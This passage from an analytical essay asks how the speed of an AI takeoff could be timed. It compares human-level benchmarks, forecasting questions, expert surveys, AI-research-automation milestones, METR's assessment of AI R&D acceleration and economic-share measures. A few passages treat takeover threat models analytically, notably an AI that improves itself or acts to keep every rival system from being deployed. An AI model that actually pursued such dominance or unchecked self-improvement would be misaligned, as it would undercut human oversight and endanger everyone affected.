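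These profiles could mark the start and end of a takeoff, with the start when a system is above the human median in all ten faculties and the end when it is above the human maximum in all of them. Burnell and colleagues intend the profiles to show a system's strengths and weaknesses and to track progress toward AGI, and don't propose using them to time a takeoff. They say that even the 99th-percentile profile would need more scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

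Starting the clock when an AI reaches the human median in all ten faculties sets a standard that most adults would probably miss. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them, because each faculty halves the group. In fact the scores would be correlated, which raises the share. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, it would be one in eleven. Under the same assumptions, an AI exactly at the median in every faculty would have more even skills than nearly any person, but ten adults in eleven would still beat it in at least one faculty.

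The end line is too low for Bostrom's purposes. Fewer than one adult in a million is a chess grandmaster, so a sample of a few thousand adults would almost certainly contain none. An AI could beat everyone in the sample and still lose to the best people. The best score also tends to rise with the size of the sample, so testing more people would tend to put the end of the takeoff later.

Neither date is available yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. If the rule requires all ten faculties, one missing test prevents anyone from declaring that AI has reached human level, though one clear failure would show that it hasn't.

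### Averages inside the faculties

Each faculty needs a single score, and the simplest method Burnell and colleagues suggest is to combine the results of all the tasks within it. This again lets strong skills make up for weak ones, now within a faculty. Motor control is a small part of the generation faculty, alongside writing and speech, so a system that writes fluently but has poor motor control might pass.

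*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a stricter version, in which the worst result counts within each family of skills as well as between families. If $\pi$ is the AI, $f$ a family of skills and $\mathcal{B}_f$ the set of test batteries for that family, then the AI's score in the family is its lowest score on any of them:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{\mathcal{B} \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, \mathcal{B})$$

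An AI reaches a level only if its score in every family meets the threshold for that level. Adding a test can never raise the lowest score, so each new test either leaves the human-level date unchanged or pushes it later. This protects against flattering results, but one badly designed test could delay the date for years. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a similar ladder of levels but is less strict at one of its upper levels, where it requires sufficiently fast improvement in only a set number of families.

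### Most tasks, or nearly all of them

An older Google DeepMind framework, usually called "Levels of AGI", grades how well a system performs separately from how general it is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compare a system with adults who have the skill in question:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
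| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level comes in a narrow version, for one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of mental tasks. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow and superhuman. A system's general level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at some. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as general but only emerging, although the chatbots were already competent at a few things, such as short essays.

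The obvious place to start the clock is Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues think fits most older ideas of AGI and may bring rapid social change. The clock would stop at the general version of Superhuman, which they call artificial superintelligence. Observers could use the dates of the two levels in between, Expert and Exceptional, to see whether the takeoff was speeding up. Morris and colleagues didn't design the levels as a clock, but they warn that international relations could become unstable if AI moves through the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can follow.

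It is less clear how many tasks a system must do well to count as general. Morris and colleagues define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent, since people's skills are uneven too. They don't give a figure. In the invented example with five skills, "most" gave year 10, four out of five gave year 14 and "all" gave year 22, so the date can vary by 12 years depending on the share chosen.

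The two Google DeepMind frameworks also compare AI with different people. One uses the median adult who finished school, who can't write a computer program and whom nearly any coding model can beat. The other uses the median skilled adult, who for programming is a working programmer. An AI could therefore pass the first level at programming years before it reached the second, which is called Competent. The difference is smaller for faculties such as memory and attention, which everybody uses.

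The choice of test matters as much as the choice of people. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, points out that the image generator DALL-E could be near the top of the scale, because it makes pictures that 99 percent of people couldn't draw, or near the bottom, because it draws people with mutant hands. An average would put it somewhere in the middle, but a weakest-skill rule would put it near the bottom.

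### Aguirre's "full" AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus, sets the starting threshold much higher. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He says that no person has this kind of intelligence, and that it is closer to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. He also defines lower grades for AI that is competitive with ordinary people or with experts over a broad range of tasks.

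He chose such a high bar partly because, like Majumdar, he thinks people differ too much for there to be a "human level" to use instead. He takes superintelligence to go beyond full AGI and outperform humanity's collective expertise.

| Proposal | Possible start line | Possible end line |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Above the median of the sample in all ten faculties | Above the best score in the sample in all ten |
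| Morris and colleagues | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks | Better than everyone over a wide range of mental tasks |
| Keep the Future Human | Top-expert level on essentially all mental tasks | Better than humanity's combined expertise |

Aguirre's start point for the takeoff is roughly the end point in "Levels of AGI". Two people timing the same AI could therefore disagree, with one announcing the end of the takeoff at about the time the other announced its beginning. Of the three end points, only Aguirre's comes close to Bostrom's.

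None of these start lines requires an AI to do manual work. Morris and colleagues left it out deliberately, and they count physical ability as extra generality but not as a condition for AGI.

### Four tests that one machine must pass

Metaculus combines many volunteers' predictions into one forecast. Its two questions about when AGI will arrive each require one system to pass four tests. The system must be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, and a bundle of separate programs doesn't qualify. The criteria for the easier question come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and those for the harder one from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site.

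| Easier question ("weakly general AI") | Harder question ("general AI") |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose the machine |
| Score 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robot hands |
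| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90 percent on average |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

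The exam criterion in the harder question is a small compromise between the rules, since it sets both an average and a floor.

The Turing test is probably the test that holds back the easier question. The other tests suit language models fairly well, although outsiders would find it hard to confirm how many SAT papers a model had trained on. A judge can unmask a commercial chatbot by asking it for something its developer forbids, or by noticing that it knows too much. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting group's predictions, calls the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast, because judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI might also pass the test but change very little if it cost more than the workers it could replace.

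The model car is probably the last test AI will pass in the harder question. Language models do some of their best work on written exams and programming, but robots were still struggling with beans and jars in August 2026.

The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported that the median forecast for the harder question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. According to the question list on Metaculus, the median was October 2032 by late July 2026 and November 8, 2030 on October 26. So after twenty months of rapid progress in AI, the median was seven months later. The February 2025 forecast also gave a one-in-four chance that such a system would exist by October 10, 2026, and the question was still open after that date. The robot requirement may explain why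 better software moved the date so little, but Metaculus doesn't publish a separate forecast for each test.

The median for the easier question also came forward between late July and late October, from August 2028 to September 3, 2027.

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) also asks about the takeoff interval, measured from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024, 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in October 2026. The uncertainty is large, since the middle half of the latest forecast runs from about 8 to 117 months.

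Adding 28.1 months to September 3, 2027 gives early January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, which must be able to pass a long Turing test and build a model car. Medians don't strictly add, and the interval question has 357 forecasters compared with roughly 1,900 for the harder AGI question, so these numbers aren't good evidence that superintelligence will come first. But anyone who combined them and started the takeoff at "general AI" would get a length of minus ten months.

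### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016, and its main question uses a weakest-skill rule. Its *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the wording, under which high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

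The surveys also cover full automation of labor, which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor should arrive at nearly the same date as high-level machine intelligence, and no later, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every occupation.

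AI researchers' survey answers put the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task. The newest edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the researchers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The earlier occupation dates in this table come from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a page on a prediction market, and the earlier task dates come from Portfolio.

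| Survey year | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has appeared in every edition, and AI Impacts remarked on it when it released the 2023 results. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, different people answered the two questions, so few respondents contradicted themselves directly. But chance differences between the groups can't explain a gap that runs in the same direction every time.

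ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a news article on the 2023 edition, suggests that machines could outdo people at every task without all jobs disappearing at once. That is true, but it doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers would do. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A large gap would make sense under that definition, but the surveys' wording is "every task".

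According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and question wording may explain part of it. One possible reason is that the word "occupation" prompts people to think of the job that will be automated last, perhaps nursing or plumbing, while "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind. If so, the occupation question is closer to what a weakest-skill rule requires, and the date people usually quote is too early by the respondents' own estimates.

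Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers invited to the survey replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate nearly two years of progress. But newer answers would only help correct how early or late the dates are overall, not the 56-year gap, which is a problem with the question.

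### What the rule gets right

The weakest-skill rule gives one start date for any fixed list of skills, and it matches what many people care about, which is whether AI could replace human workers completely. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual pace. The job then takes a tenth as long, so each worker's output rises tenfold. If AI does 99 percent, output rises a hundredfold. The person stops limiting the pace only when AI does everything. The last few skills could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones together.

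The same arithmetic is also a reason against the rule. A tenfold rise in output per worker across the economy would be one of the largest changes in history, yet a weakest-skill rule would date the start of the takeoff after it.

### The list, the trivial skill and the late date

The start date depends heavily on which skills are on the list, and manual skill makes the biggest difference. If handwork counts, AI had not reached human level by the end of November 2026, however good it was at other skills. The date could be close if handwork is left out. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, sees a substantial chance that in 2027 developers will build a system that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. A looser list brings the date closer still. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey that defined AGI as matching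 a well-trained person on a "wide range" of intellectual tasks. Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 22.3 percent said that it already existed. AI Impacts surveyed different researchers, but it is hard to imagine a fifth of any group saying that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Under a strict rule, the clock can also wait for something that doesn't matter. AI Impacts gives the example that if a small part of the population prefers human waiters, machines will never take over the whole job, but almost nothing else depends on whether they do. It concludes that replacing people in *all* economically useful skills is too high a bar for what most people mean by human-level AI. Its surveys exclude some such cases by telling respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, but they still include unimportant skills that are simply hard for machines.

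The most serious problem with waiting is that the date may come after the effects people wanted warning of. AI Impacts itself cautions that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any AI technically qualifies. Many people already expect this order. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of staff at Anthropic think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The year 2030 is 12 years before the researchers' median date for every task and 68 years before their date for every occupation. Anthropic's staff have an interest in the company's success, and the public has little information, so this is evidence only of what people expect.

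Mathematics may already be an example. In *AI #196*, a newsletter post from late November 2026, Zvi now treats the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help as an accomplished fact, and reports that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof should be easier for mathematicians to study. If it survives their checks, AI will have helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics before a clock that waits for the weakest skill, such as a robot's ability to open a jar, has started.

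The usual fix is to require nearly all skills instead of all of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AGI is close, has a bet of this kind with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both accept that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality.

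Allowing two failures is enough to keep a trivial task from setting the date, but the rule counts all failures equally. An AI that can't wait tables or cut hair scores eight out of ten, the same as one that can't learn from experience or keep a year-long project on course. Yet the first might transform an economy, while the second might need a person beside it all day.

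## Can the clock follow only the skills that matter most, such as AI research?

One way to judge how much a missing skill matters is to ask what an AI could do to the world with that skill. By that test, only a few skills matter for timing a takeoff. The leading candidate is AI research, because an AI that is good at it can help build better AI.

### The case for ignoring most skills

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2018 online discussion of takeoff speeds that "human-level intelligence" is a bad concept and that neither of Bostrom's lines marks anything of strategic importance. In his view, an AI could start to improve itself before it was superintelligent, and a superintelligent AI might still be unable to dominate the world. He suggested asking instead whether an AI is as good technically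 as an average engineer in at least one real scientific field, with all its complications, and whether it could keep every rival system from being deployed.

The time between the first yes and the second is a takeoff interval that doesn't depend on lagging skills such as handwork or limericks. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected only months to pass between AI that beats people at everything and explosive technological change. He doubted that those months mattered, because he expected humanity's fate to be settled before they began.

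A missing skill is reassuring only if an AI needs it to do what people are worried about. People are unusually good at recognizing faces, but an AI that was bad at it could still design a weapon. AI can also make up for a missing skill with a different one. When chess programs first beat the champions, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions, but the programs won by searching through far more moves. An AI with poor judgment about which experiments to run might likewise get by if it tried as many promising ideas at once as its computing power allowed.

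Go shows the limits of following only the skills that matter most. Programs stronger than any professional turned out to have a blind spot that amateurs could exploit to beat them. This weakness hadn't delayed the date when machines passed the best people, but it mattered once an opponent looked for it.

### Six milestones, from coding to nearly everything

The AI Futures Project has turned this idea into a sequence of milestones. It splits AI research into two skills, coding and "research taste", which covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The oldest definition in the table comes from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of the project's 2025 scenario about a takeoff in 2027. Most of the others come from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

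| Milestone | Definition | Skills it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of a company's computing budget, the company can run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer | Coding, without deciding what to build |
| Automated coder | Replaces the project's entire coding staff | Coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Has the taste of the top human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete | All of AI research |
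| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the project's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one | All of AI research |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly all mental skills |
| Superintelligence | Is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly all mental skills |

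The first four milestones in the list concern AI research, but the last two require nearly every mental skill. The project says that its model mainly tracks how far AI can automate and speed up research on AI software, and that it calculates the general milestones "very roughly". A clock that runs from the automated coder to superintelligence therefore starts with one skill and ends with almost all of them. The resulting length can't be negative, but it includes the time the other skills take to catch up. In the example with five invented skills, starting at the first and ending at the last gave 26 years, the longest answer in the table.

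Someone who wants the same skills at both ends could stop the clock at the superintelligent AI researcher. That works only if there is a scale for measuring the gap between the top and median human researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the top researcher produces ten times as much progress as the median one, and that the end line is two such gaps above the top researcher. If the median is 1 and the gap is measured by subtraction, the gap is 9 and the end line is 28. If the gap is measured as a ratio, it is ten and the end line is 1,000. An AI could take much longer to reach 1,000 than 28.

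*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also changes the definition of the automated coder, to the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could prefer that even if its AI still failed at a tenth of the work, provided the AI did the rest fast enough to compensate. So a strong skill can outweigh a weak one, as in an average, whereas replacing the entire staff requires the AI to do every coding task the staff did. The new definition is more realistic, but no company has to make that choice, so outsiders will probably never know when this point is reached.

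### What the milestones say about speed

In the project's model, the takeoff is fast if each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort, but AI's research taste also improves, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves fast enough to make up for the scarcer ideas, the doublings speed up even without extra computing power or better coding. Better coding matters less and less at this stage because chips for experiments run short. If ideas become harder to find too quickly, the takeoff stalls until more computing power arrives.

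In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, estimated a 30 percent chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 percent. His estimates were higher partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

The forecast start dates have been less stable. The group's earlier model put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 model put it in 2032. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of mid-2028 for the automated coder. Part of the shift came after he saw a single impressive AI model and cut his guess of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80 percent success from three years to one.

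Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Coding uplift is closer than a time horizon to what full automation means, but extrapolating it depends on a good measurement of uplift.

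In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It would also have to do the coding, so the automated coder can't arrive later. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

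The group moved its dates because of evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research more than the group's 2027 scenario had predicted for this stage. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the real world was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure, but it was behind on the scenario's other numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027, even without allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

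### How much AI research does AI do?

The evidence behind the new dates comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

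The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) points out that the released models alone don't show this clearly. Their scores could be read as one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included.

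METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, which implies a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

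Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that, for the most part, no one knows how convincing the underlying data is. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

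According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate of a doubling is the best available, but it describes progress at one company on tasks that computers can grade.

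Other measures of AI's part in research give very different numbers:

- **Code.** Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality.
- **Opinion.** Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence.
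- **Leadership.** Anthropic's index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Of the three, the leadership index comes closest to what a takeoff clock should measure, because it tracks who is doing the work. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extrapolating six months of data that far is risky, and going from 90 to 100 percent may be harder than going from 1 to 26 percent.

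OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its own milestone, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

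An independent check by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found less favorable results. It gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the agents succeeded at coding and fell short on the rest of the research, which matches the AI Futures Project's distinction between an automated coder and a superhuman researcher.

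### Developers already draw lines by domain

AI developers tighten their safeguards without waiting to establish whether a model has reached human level. Their safety frameworks set separate thresholds for different dangers, and a model can cross one while remaining well below another.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above, in September. Those seven or so months are a sort of takeoff interval for one skill, though its true start is vague because OpenAI applied the first label as a precaution. Biology has moved differently. Anthropic said in June that its Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In September it judged Claude Opus 5.5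 to be below that threshold too. The two companies use different rules, so these results don't form a single profile, but a government can act on the results from either company.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which is a weakest-skill rule for a single workplace. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

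The second test is more useful for a clock because it can detect a takeoff while people are still doing part of the work. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Even so, the date when Anthropic reached the line is unclear:

- **July 15.** Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. By METR's calculation, the figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.
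- **November 9.** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but that the assessment is uncertain.
- **November 10.** A filing for Anthropic's stock market listing says that the company has met the threshold, on the basis of what it expects from future models.

Anthropic wrote the definition and has more data on this question than anyone, yet the candidate dates for the second test still span four months, and the first test hasn't been met. Four months is much shorter than the decades between skills such as chess and manual work. It hardly matters for a takeoff that lasts several years, but it could be a third of one that lasts a single year.

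Policy proposals have also started to focus on AI research. In a November essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to its 14-day wait.

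### AI research is a bundle of skills

Timing only AI research reduces the problem of uneven skills but doesn't remove it, because AI's skills are also uneven within AI research. The success rates of OpenAI's agents varied widely across kinds of technical jobs, and METR's staff did not find the tests that AI designed useful. McCandlish wrote that, based on METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

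The gap between a 12-fold gain reported by individuals and a doubling for the company might come from this unevenness. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest as it was, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose the polls are accurate and AI speeds up 45 percent of the work. With $s = 12$, the whole company goes 1.7 times as fast, which matches the share of the speedup that METR attributes to AI. With $s = 6$, roughly what the staff had reported a few months earlier, it goes 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the gain on the skills that AI is good at therefore adds little. Even if AI did that 45 percent instantly, the company would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other 55 percent would take as long as before.

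The poll estimates are probably too high, and staff can move to the kinds of work that AI speeds up, which raises $f$. So 45 percent is only an illustration. But the formula shows why the last parts of AI research to improve could decide when a takeoff begins. If the bottleneck is research taste, or the wait for chips to run experiments, an AI far better than the best human programmers won't start a takeoff by itself. That makes the superhuman AI researcher a better starting marker than the automated coder, though its date still depends on the weakest skill in a much shorter list.

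Bensinger's first question avoids this by asking about only one area of science, and about an average engineer. Whether AI has passed that level is debatable. The best agents can do some week-long software tasks, but Epoch AI found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments might or might not count, depending on whether the judge thinks an engineer needs to choose experiments.

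### A fast clock in one skill

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI has become impressive at mathematics and coding but doubts that this means much for the rest of the economy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares AI developers to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. The best of those people might learn other hard jobs well, but the country wouldn't get rich, because the world buys little mathematical advice and skill in mathematics transfers only weakly to other work. He expects that even an explosive improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

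Hanson also doubts the METR result. He suggests it might reflect a one-time jump, tests that no longer measure much, developers aiming at the metrics, or a shift of computing power toward reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR's finding about computing power rules out faster growth in the total as the cause, but a change in how Anthropic divides the total could still have contributed. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

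Hanson's best economic evidence is that the total wages of software engineers haven't noticeably risen, as he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. A commenter replies that it is too early to see this, since even the quicker companies probably began to adapt only about half a year ago, and none of them has been through an annual review or a hiring plan since. Another says that colleagues have to understand and trust a change to their software before they accept it, so a better program may go unused. Both replies are plausible, but they support Hanson's wider point more than they weaken it. If the rest of the economy takes years to absorb what AI can already do, the date of a breakthrough in AI research is a poor guide to when most people will feel its effects.

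Nobody knows whether automated research would quickly improve AI's other skills, so a takeoff that is over in AI research may have only started elsewhere. The warning time in cybersecurity could be very short, since OpenAI already places a model at its Critical level there, while a hospital might have years before AI could do most of its work.

Bensinger's second question depends on how an AI compares with its rivals. To stop all competing systems, an AI needs a lead over them, however far they all surpass people. Hanson thinks that one AI far better than the others at military and security coding could upset the balance of power, but that this is much less of a problem if many companies sell similar abilities to most customers. In that case no system could stop the others, and a clock set to run until one does would keep running, even if they were all superintelligent.

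## Can takeoff speed be measured without the idea of human level?

Combining skills into a score, waiting for the last skill to pass human level, and following only a few skills all require comparing AI with people skill by skill. Another approach is to track AI's effect on the world. AI Impacts has described takeoff this way, as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Influence is hard to measure, so the best-known proposals measure the economy, though a capability index can also track the pace of improvement without a human standard.

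### AI's share of economic activity

Baumann objected that "human-level AI" would arrive only at the end of the transition, and proposed instead timing how long AI takes to grow from 10 to 90 percent of world economic activity. He counts only systems that make decisions on their own in some relevant sense, which excludes ordinary software. He admits that it may be hard to say who or what produced a given output when people and machines work together, but thinks people can judge this reasonably well.

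The same measure can show acceleration, for example if AI takes eight years to go from 10 to 50 percent and two more to reach 90. The measure also works whether AI is one powerful machine or thousands of services sold by different companies, which is an advantage over Bostrom's single curve.

Baumann mentions two awkward cases. AI might gain a large share by doing new tasks that people could never do profitably, so the share would rise without AI replacing anybody. Or AI might be able to do a great deal while nobody deploys it, perhaps for legal reasons. He would then ask what share AI *could* take over. This fix is sensible, but it replaces something statisticians might observe with the judgment he wanted to avoid, about what AI can do as well as people.

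He also doubts that a wall clock is the best way to time the transition. If minds ran on computers, or people had enhanced their own biology, the whole world might move 20 times as fast, and one year would hold as many events as 20 do now. He suggests two other kinds of time:

- **Economic time** counts growth. The world economy currently doubles about every 20 years, so a takeoff during which it quadruples lasts 40 years of economic time, however short it is on the calendar.
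- **Political time** counts changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values, with an average year today as the unit.

Baumann thinks a takeoff could easily be fast in calendar time and much slower on the other two measures. Of those two, political time is harder to use. If power shifts steadily in one direction, ten units of change correspond to ten calendar years. If it shifts at random, total change grows only with the square root of time, so ten units correspond to a hundred years.

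Bostrom wanted to estimate how long people have to react, and calendar time still seems best for that unless they speed up too. A parliament that needs a year to pass a law will still need a year if the economy doubles in the meantime.

### How cheap AI can shrink its own share

A worse problem with the share measure is that AI's share of the economy can fall because AI has improved. Agriculture's share of rich economies shrank this way when machines let a few people feed everyone and food became cheap.

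How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between kinds of work when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, work that becomes 1 percent cheaper attracts only about half a percent more use relative to other work, so its share of spending falls. Suppose that AI does 90 percent of tasks, that people do the rest, and that $p$ is the cost of AI's work relative to people's. Then

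$$\text{AI's share of spending} = \frac{0.9\sqrt{p}}{0.9\sqrt{p} + 0.1}.$$

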